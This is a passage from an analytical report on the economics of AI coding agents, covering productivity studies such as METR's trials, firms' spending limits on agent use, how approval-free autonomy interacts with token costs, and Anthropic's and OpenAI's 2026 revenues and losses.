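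An 80% share of tokens also doesn't imply an 80% share of revenue. Menlo estimates that open-source models account for 19% of enterprise usage but only 4% of spending, so they cost less than a fifth as much per unit of use as other models. If agents do much of their work on cheap models, or mostly reread cached text at a discount, their share of spending is well below their share of tokens.

### Features that remove the approvals

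Developers have steadily added ways to run agents unattended since GitHub launched its background agent in May 2025. Osmani lists many of them in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Claude Code has commands to run sessions in the background, repeat a task in a loop and start a task on a schedule. Codex has cloud sessions, automations and a goal mode. At the top of Osmani's scale, a coordinating agent works through a backlog continuously and a person steps in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

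The best-documented change does not fit well with the idea that revenue from metered tokens explains all of this. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it began with individual and team subscribers, who have fixed allowances and bring in no extra revenue until they buy credits or move to a larger plan. A company trying to sell more tokens would have started with the customers who pay by the token. Agent teams, the feature that multiplies token use most, were still off by default that month.

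The change also makes later approval data harder to interpret, because a high rate among today's subscribers may show only that they left the settings alone.

### Buyers pay for finished work

An engineering manager wants working software and doesn't value the tokens used to produce it. If an agent costs $4 a run and succeeds half the time, and an engineer spends $10 worth of time checking each result, a finished task costs ($4 + $10) ÷ 0.5, or $28. A competing agent that costs $7 a run but succeeds nine times in ten lowers this to about $19, so the buyer should prefer it even though it uses more tokens. If a third agent matches that success rate at $4 a run, a finished task costs less than $16, and the buyer would switch again.

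Reliability is still a problem for the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. As long as this is the case, it can be worth paying for extra tokens to check and retry work.

AI developers already compete on the cost of a finished task. Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus advertises a 40% reduction in that cost with Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, customers must buy two thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue level. Anthropic's cost guide also contains pages of advice on spending less, such as using a cheaper model for most work, keeping teams of agents small, shutting them down when they finish, and writing specific requests. Some default settings increase spending, however. Claude Code uses extended reasoning by default,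 which can add tens of thousands of tokens to a request at the output price. Anthropic's stated reason is that Claude Code does better work that way.

The growth in traffic suggests that customers, within their budgets, have so far bought far more extra work than efficiency has saved. If that stopped, a developer that meters usage would no longer earn more just because its agents ran longer. It would still have a reason to remove approvals, because the engineer's $10 is the largest part of the cost in all three examples above. An agent that needs less of an engineer's time is worth more to the buyer, so its developer can charge more for it under any pricing scheme.

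## Whether coding agents make software teams more productive

Businesses will keep buying coding agents only if their teams deliver more with them, or if the businesses believe they do. Researchers have studied how long tasks take, how much each developer produces, how good the code is, and what the firm gains. As of late 2026, it is fairly clear that developers complete more changes with agents than without them. The gain in new software that reaches users is much smaller, and there is little evidence about the effect on a firm's income.

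### Time per task

For years, the most repeated productivity figure came from a study by GitHub's own researchers, who asked 95 developers to build a small web server. Those with Copilot finished 55% faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. But this was a single two-hour exercise that started from scratch, while most professional work means changing a large existing program.

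METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ran a randomized trial of how AI affects productivity on real programming work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of early 2025.

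The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a large speedup is unlikely for this group. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well.

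Some critics attributed the result to inexperience with Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant with more than 50 hours of prior Cursor use was 38% faster. That is a single person, though, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI helps more. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models used in the study are several generations out of date.

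METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably did make developers faster by then, but it considers these figures unreliable for judging how much faster.

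The trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

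A participant in METR's trial described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the one task, the trial finds no saving. METR notes that this affects only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved.

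Autonomy also made tasks harder to time, because participants often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to report how long the first task had taken. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its user then reviews the result for five, the task took 35 minutes of elapsed time but only five minutes of the user's time. Time per task was a good measure for code completion, but it works badly for unattended runs. METR's plans include shorter, more intensive trials, as well as experiments that give some developers AI for every task and others for none.

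### Felt and measured speed

Developers who refuse to work without a tool clearly value it, but it may not make them faster. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%. The economists and machine learning experts whom Becker and colleagues consulted were even further off, predicting average reductions of 39% and 38%.

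The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take longer were reasonably accurate. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw the difference they were asked to estimate. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

Surveys since then have produced larger estimates. VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. The tools have improved enough that these estimates may be more accurate than those from 2025. But they are still impressions, and in the one trial that compared impressions with measured time, the impressions were wrong about whether AI saved time.

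### Output per developer

The largest experiments on output tested code completion, before agents were common. The economist Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analyzed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, which gave Copilot to a random selection of just under 5,000 developers. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week. The standard error was ten percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. These results can't be extrapolated to agents, because code completion only saves typing and leaves the rest of the work to the developer.

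The main studies of agents compare people or firms that chose to use them with others that didn't. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organizations that adopted Cursor's agent with eight others. LeadDev reports that the adopters merged 39% more pull requests. The comparison group was small, and firms that adopt a new tool early may differ from the rest in other ways.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article on the same study, reports that experienced developers more often asked the agent for a plan before it wrote any code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. Anthropic's data on Claude Code similarly showed that experts got more work out of each prompt than novices.

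Microsoft has the most direct evidence from inside a large company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Larridin, which sells software for tracking AI spending, gives the 95% confidence interval as 14.5% to 33.7% and notes that the gain did not fade significantly over the four months. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Copilot CLI, but its researchers could see who used the tools, whereas most earlier studies had to guess from traces in public code. The engineers had also had access to other forms of Copilot for years, so the 24% is in addition to any gains from those.

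In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, since a non-adopter from the same year might be using AI privately. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 109%.

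Part of that increase could come from people adopting new tools when they happen to be busy. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting rise of 23%, too small to explain most of the increase. The average also gives occasional programmers as much weight as full-time ones. Among the most active quarter of developers, who more closely resemble a company's engineers, commits rose by 62%.

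### Why more code is not the same as more software

In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for work of the same expected length, but the work took longer. A manager who counted lines would have mistaken this slowdown for a large gain. Counts of commits and pull requests are somewhat better measures, but a team can raise them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so splitting probably doesn't explain their results.

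They also measured each later stage of the work, up to the release of a new version for people to use.

| What they counted | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers using agents produced more than eight times as much code but released only a fifth more software. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code and hardly at all among adopters of Codex.

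The reason is largely arithmetic. Suppose a team needs 30 working days to deliver a feature. It spends ten days writing code, eight reviewing and testing, and twelve deciding what to build, designing it and releasing it. An agent then makes writing code three times as fast.

| Days spent on | Before | Writing three times as fast | The same, but review takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
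| Reviewing and testing | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Everything else | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Total | 30.0 | 23.3 | 31.3 |

The team finishes the feature in 23.3 days instead of 30, so it can deliver 29% more features, even though coding is three times as fast. In general, if a fraction *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Even if writing code took no time, the other 20 days of work would remain, so output could rise by at most 50%.

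The last column shows how the gain can disappear. Someone has to review the agent's code, which may take longer because no colleague wrote it and can explain it. If reviewing and testing take twice as long, the team is slower than it was without the agent.

Code review can also limit a team's output when the number of reviewers is fixed. Suppose developers finish nine changes a week and their colleagues have time to review ten. If agents help the developers finish three times as many changes, or 27 a week, the team can still merge only ten. That is 11% more, so customers notice little difference, and the other 17 changes join the review queue each week. To merge more, the firm has to hire reviewers, review less carefully, or let software do some of the reviewing.

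Demirer and colleagues built a model of this effect. Each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort. If the previous stage delivers *x* times as much and people put in the same effort as before, their estimates imply that the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

(0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The steep exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives a rise of about 54% in the number of files changed, which is the next stage, and the measured rise was 51%. Even with unlimited code, the formula gives a rise of at most 59%. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and they chose its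 two parameters to fit the code completion data, so the close match doesn't independently confirm the model.

Agents did better than this model predicts in the middle of the process. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents do some of the later work as well as writing code. Background agents, for example, open pull requests themselves. The bottleneck therefore moves as agents take on more stages. A firm whose reviewers are overloaded needs agents that test and check their own work well enough for people to review less of it. So the bottleneck that limits today's gains also gives firms a reason to want more autonomy, provided the agents are reliable enough to be trusted.

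### Quality

Extra output is worth less if the code is harder to maintain. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects. The adopters added almost four times as many lines of code as expected in the first month and 48% more than expected in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41%, and neither went back down.

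He and colleagues argue that the messier code slowed later work. It probably did to some extent, but by their estimates complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the gain in speed. They suggest some developers also grew frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Larger programs have more warnings and more complexity whoever writes them, and once the researchers allowed for size and other changes in the projects, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so they may have lacked the reviewers a company would use to keep such problems out.

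*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied similar methods to agents that open their own pull requests. Commits rose by 36% in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, but by an insignificant 3% on average in projects that already used AI in their code editors. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. In the second group, the rise began two months before the first agent-written change, so agents can't be the only cause.

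The second group's lack of a speed gain seems to conflict with Microsoft's results, because Microsoft's engineers had also long used AI. Timing may explain the difference. Most of these projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, and the data end that November. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. Studies of coding agents go out of date quickly, and those that found fading gains mostly cover older models.

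It is less clear whether newer models have also solved the quality problem. In Sarkar's study, firms did not undo merged changes significantly more often in the short run, which suggests that agents were not producing large amounts of obviously broken code. Damage that takes longer to appear would not show up in that measure. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm developers' understanding, which matters because people can't properly review code they don't understand. But *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) associates written rules for agents, stored alongside a project's code, with a smaller loss of quality. Those rules may help, or careful teams may be more likely to write them.

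### What the firm gets for its money

Evidence about whole organizations is sparse. According to *Vibe Coding*, DORA, a research program that surveys software teams, found in 2024 that individual developers reported gains while their organizations delivered software more slowly and less reliably. That was before most firms used agents. In consumer software, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. People may not have time for more apps, however good they are. The figures also exclude software that many companies build for their own use, so they would not show any savings there.

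Firms can at least compare what they spend with what their engineers produce. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a software company, for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light users. Much of the extra token use may be for useful work that commits don't capture. In a company survey, technical staff reported using agents for work other than writing code, such as research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. The study can't separate that work from waste, and neither can most employers, because they see only the token count.

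Even small gains can pay, however, because engineers cost far more than tokens. If an engineer costs the employer $15,000 a month, the $234 monthly bill of the supervised user in the earlier example pays for itself once the engineer delivers 1.6% more. The $1,404 bill of the engineer who reviews finished runs requires 9.4%. Shrinking Microsoft's 24% by as much as the gains on GitHub shrank between pull requests and releases gives a rough estimate of the actual gain, about 7%, worth roughly $1,100 a month. By this estimate, ordinary use easily pays for itself, but the heaviest use may not. The estimate combines two very different groups of developers and leaves out the effects of poorer code, so only the broad contrast deserves much confidence.

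The JetBrains figures also suggest that returns diminish. Even if 10% more commits meant 10% more useful work, doubling the bill would be worth $1,500 a month. That easily justifies going from $234 to $468, but barely justifies going from $1,404 to $2,808. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues cite a company that ordered its teams to double the number of merged pull requests. The teams did so, but the company's AI spending rose at least 20-fold. If it started at $50 per engineer, a 20-fold rise would have bought twice the output for another $950 a month. Whether that was a good deal depends on the starting bill and on what the extra changes were worth, neither of which can be worked out from the ratio.

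### Measured gains, expected gains or fear

Measured gains are large enough to justify ordinary use of coding agents, but they can't be the main reason spending on coding products grew 7.7-fold in the year to September 2026. The strongest evidence for the agents came out in May and July 2026, after much of that growth had happened. Research published through 2025 had reported a slowdown in METR's trial and a fading gain in open-source projects. Some firms presumably had encouraging figures of their own. But Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the company still saw no clear link between token use and finished features.

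Some of the spending seems to come more from fear of falling behind. Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for AI spending, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, and executives at Nvidia and Meta expect strong engineers to run up token bills equal to a sizable part of their pay. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees gamed it. Measured results alone would give a firm no reason to set a minimum, but it might set one if it thought its staff needed practice before the benefits appeared. These policies therefore don't clearly show whether firms are acting on fear or on expected benefits.

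Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that a Microsoft engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI for the first time were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. The odds were 82% higher when the engineer's own manager used it. Both associations were much weaker for continued use. Colleagues and managers may get people to try an agent, but people seem to need better reasons to keep using it.

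Expected gains explain the spending best. Developers feel faster, managers see more code, and each new model gives them reason to think the next will be better. These expectations have some basis, since measured gains are positive and have grown as models improved, but they are much larger than the gains firms can show in delivered software. If buyers stopped expecting such gains, the quotas and the heaviest use would be easiest to cut, but the $234 a month for an ordinary engineer would still be easy to justify.

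## What buyers do when the bills rise

By June 2026, some firms that had pushed their staff to use more AI were limiting how much those staff could spend on it. Their reaction is a test of how firmly demand supports autonomy, because metered bills grow fastest when agents run unattended.

Axios reported alarm over AI costs just after Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. This is weaker evidence against coding agents than it sounds. The survey covers AI of all kinds, a saving of 5% may still exceed what the tools cost, and cost savings don't include the value of extra features a software team delivers by using agents. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

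An AI consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's revenue averaged just under $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter, so the bill would have been about 13% of a month's sales. That is possible, but a secondhand account of an unnamed company is weak evidence for such a large figure.

On June 24, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast assumes that more tools move to metered pricing, that light users become regular ones, and that AI companies raise prices to pay for infrastructure and make a profit. Gartner gives neither a salary nor a starting cost. If the salary is $10,000 a month and today's bill is $200, the middle of Anthropic's published range, the bill would have to grow 50-fold. The whole coding market grew 7.7-fold in a year, and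 two more years at that rate would multiply it by 59. Each developer's bill would therefore have to grow about as fast as the whole market did, even though the market's growth included new users. That seems unlikely for the average developer. However, Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites Ramp data showing that the heaviest corporate users already spend about $7,500 per employee per month.

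The assumption about prices is also doubtful. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of running a very large model would fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, though it expected AI developers to keep part of the saving.

### Spending limits at named firms

Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. Walmart capped the use of its internal AI agents. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta began curbing what its staff spent on Anthropic's models and other AI tools. Databricks, a data software company, still sets no limit for its engineers.

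Uber's limit is high compared with typical spending. Anthropic puts the cost of Claude Code below $30 per active day for 90% of enterprise users, which comes to less than $540 over 18 working days. The engineer in the earlier example, who keeps three background agents running for $1,404 a month, would also stay under the limit. It prevents extreme bills, like the $150,000 a month that Landymore reports for a single employee at another business, but doesn't restrict most unattended work.

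Accenture's $29 limit on Claude spending, which looked much stricter, covers only what the company pays centrally (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Anything above it goes on a project's budget and needs authorization. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that some employees had been spending up to $1,000 a month. At Anthropic's average of $13 a day, $29 pays for about two days of coding. Accenture told Forbes that it had not put a firm limit on access, although one employee reportedly lost access altogether.

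When employees have to justify spending on coding agents, a consultant with a paying client can keep using them, while one who is experimenting without a project probably can't. But a manager can approve a budget once without reviewing what the agent does with it.

### Cheaper suppliers and cheaper models

Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and many saw the effect when their contracts came up for renewal. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licenses. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage and settled for $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times the previous year's, and Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew because Claude Code was a better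 deal.

The consulting firm refused to pay Cursor an extra $1.3 million, but it did not cut its overall AI spending. It expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. Its hard bargaining is therefore evidence about Cursor's position rather than the firm's demand for agents.

Other firms have replaced both products with open-source harnesses (the software around the model). Constantin reports savings of up to 97%. A free harness removes the tool maker's markup, but the firm still pays for a model, so savings that large presumably also depend on cheaper models or far fewer tokens. 张 describes a less drastic approach, in which companies send simple tasks to cheap or open models and keep the expensive ones for hard work. Microsoft and Databricks sell software that monitors and limits AI use, and Factory has released a router that chooses a model for each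 task.

Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential." Switching is a risk to Anthropic's revenue, but the customer's agents may keep working as before.

### What each saving does to autonomy

The engineer with three background agents could save money in several ways. The table uses the earlier example's rate of 5 million tokens per hour.

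| | Agent hours a month | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Work between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 216 | $1.30 | $1,404 | 30 minutes |
| Half as many runs | 108 | $1.30 | $702 | 30 minutes |
| Same runs, model at half the price | 216 | $0.65 | $702 | 30 minutes |
| Approving every step | 36 | $1.30 | $234 | 15 seconds |

If buyers run agents less often, the agents do less work, but each remaining run is as autonomous as before. Switching to a cheaper model preserves both the amount of work and the autonomy, at least if the model can handle the tasks. Only closer supervision makes the agents less autonomous.

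High token bills give a firm little reason to supervise agents more closely. Close supervision produces the smallest token bill, but people's time costs more than the tokens. At $15,000 a month for 160 hours of work, the 36 hours this engineer spends on decisions cost the employer $3,375. Including tokens, an hour of agent work costs about $100 with step-by-step approval and $22 with review of finished runs. To pay for itself, closer supervision would have to make each hour of agent work more than four times as valuable. It might do so for a delicate change to a payment system, but is unlikely to for routine work.

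Some of Gartner's advice points toward less autonomy. In its June announcement, Gartner blames overspending partly on "ungoverned autonomy" and tells managers to decide which tasks developers should lead, which they should share with an agent, and which the agent should lead alone. It also recommends breaking work into smaller tasks that cheaper models can handle, which would probably shorten runs. But Gartner accepts fully agent-led work as a normal category. None of the press accounts of Uber, Walmart, AT&T, Meta or Accenture mentions a firm telling engineers to approve more of an agent's steps.

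Token limits can interrupt an agent, which technically returns a decision to a person. But they are a crude safeguard, because an agent can delete a database with a few cents' worth of tokens, while a harmless search through old files can use up the day's allowance.

### The slowdown in revenue growth

If limits and substitution had seriously weakened demand, the effect should appear quickly in AI developers' sales. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered tokens, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes, so when a customer cuts its usage, its bill falls the same month.

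Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Some slowdown was inevitable, because four more quarters of 144% growth would have brought quarterly revenue to about $410 billion. But the drop was steep, and it came right after the wave of spending limits.

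Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. That would be a serious problem for Anthropic because it has promised to buy so much compute. The customer figures don't look like saturation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But most of that rise probably came before the limits, so the figure can't rule out a recent change.

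Falling prices explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic says that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52%.

Competition probably explains more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to users' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, or about $3.3 billion, to about $10 billion, according to figures in Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Even if all of that increase had gone to Anthropic, Anthropic would have grown by 75%, only about half the earlier rate. Other rivals may have taken some of the rest.

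Mowshowitz also mentions claims that summer holidays hold down usage, which could have lowered it in July and August. Most people were back at work by September, yet press figures suggested that monthly revenue had barely risen since July.

Growth returned in October. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. Three months at that pace would amount to 48% growth, about the same as in the third quarter. Anthropic bases the metered part of its run-rate on the latest 28 days, so a single strong month can exaggerate the trend. But if demand had really run out in September, revenue should not have grown this much in October.

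OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, stalled. Its run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and 20% below plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report partly attributes this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. On OpenRouter, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 in the same period after its release, according to Huxiu. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers did not raise their spending as OpenAI had expected.

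OpenAI also earns a great deal from consumers, so its total revenue is a poor measure of demand for coding agents. The company says its run-rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter, but no comparable figure exists for October or November. Together, the two companies' results are consistent with a market in which buyers have become more careful and readily switch to whichever model they currently prefer. Such buyers can move much of their spending away from one developer without reducing the total amount of unattended work.

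### Whether cheaper work raises total use

*Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester from around June, says that some organizations had already pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. Forrester expected Anthropic to put cost efficiency ahead of new capability for a while. Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus advertises a 40% lower cost per task for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5. The model doesn't seem to have gotten worse as a result, since one early tester of GPT-6.2 still recommended Opus 5.5 over it for coding. The 40% is Anthropic's own figure, though, and a firm's saving will depend on its tasks.

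When the cost per task falls, customers nearly always buy more tasks. Whether they also spend more depends on how strongly they respond, which economists measure by the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, each 1% fall in price raises use by about 1%, and total spending stays the same. After a 40% price cut, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean 29% more tasks but 23% less revenue for the developer. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy 115% more tasks and revenue would rise by 29%. Agents do more work in both cases, but the developer has more money for its next model only in the second.

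For an engineer who has reached a fixed spending limit, the elasticity is exactly 1. If a task costs 40% less, an engineer at Uber's $1,500 limit can run 67% more tasks for the same money. A dollar limit therefore allows more agent work as tasks get cheaper, unless the firm keeps lowering it.

So far, total use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Constantin reports that agents tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed. But agents also became much more capable, and firms would have bought more of their work even at the old price, so the increase doesn't establish that demand is highly elastic. The tasks changed as well. In its March forecast, Gartner estimated that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Gartner (2026) predicted in August that the cost of running a typical agent workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028 despite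 cheaper tokens, because workflows would become more complex.

Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose by 14% in October, when the cheaper Opus 5.5 was on sale for at least part of the month. If customers had mainly used the cheaper model to cut their bills, revenue should have fallen or stalled. New customers and business won back from OpenAI could also explain the rise, so it is not yet clear how much of it came from existing customers giving their agents more to do.

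## Whether customers or investors pay for the next models

Anthropic's customers paid it $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and investors paid it $117.6 billion for new shares that November. If investors pay for the next models, spending on coding agents may matter less than some argue.

But customers can pay for AI development in more than one way. Their spending may cover a developer's current bills without funding additional research, and it may also be why investors are willing to pay. Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments contain enough figures to examine each of these separately.

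### Who pays today's costs

Anthropic's operating expenses over the nine months were $34.5 billion, more than half of it for compute and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, so customers covered about 96% of the company's spending, including research. They had covered far less a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a $2.1 billion operating loss on $1.2 billion in revenue for the first half of 2025.

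OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter.

| | Revenue | Operating expenses | Share covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
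| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, adjusted | $17.0 billion | $14.4 billion | 118% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, adjusted | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |

Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude the costs of share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. OpenAI may exclude other items, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable, but different definitions are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

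Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 because its revenue had grown much faster than its compute bill. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the company's prospectus, Parekh (2026) calculates that compute and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. According to Rijo, the company mainly blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute bought under its long-term contracts. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

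The cost of research is harder to establish than the total. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $940 million on compute and took in $376 million. Unless it sold Claude far below cost, most of that compute must have gone to research and free users, and investors must have paid for it. *Private Company Research Note* puts training costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion, nearly as much as that year's revenue of $4.6 billion. This fits the first-quarter figures, but the profile is anonymous and deserves little weight. By the second quarter of 2026, compute for research and customers together cost less than half of revenue, so customers were paying for the research too.

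### Why most of the $80.7 billion loss is on paper

Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $10 billion and can convert the loan into shares at the price from when the company was worth $380 billion. If the company's valuation rises to $965 billion, those shares are worth $25.4 billion. Anthropic now owes something worth $15.4 billion more than it borrowed, and it records the difference as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Once the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company than they would if the investor had paid the new price.

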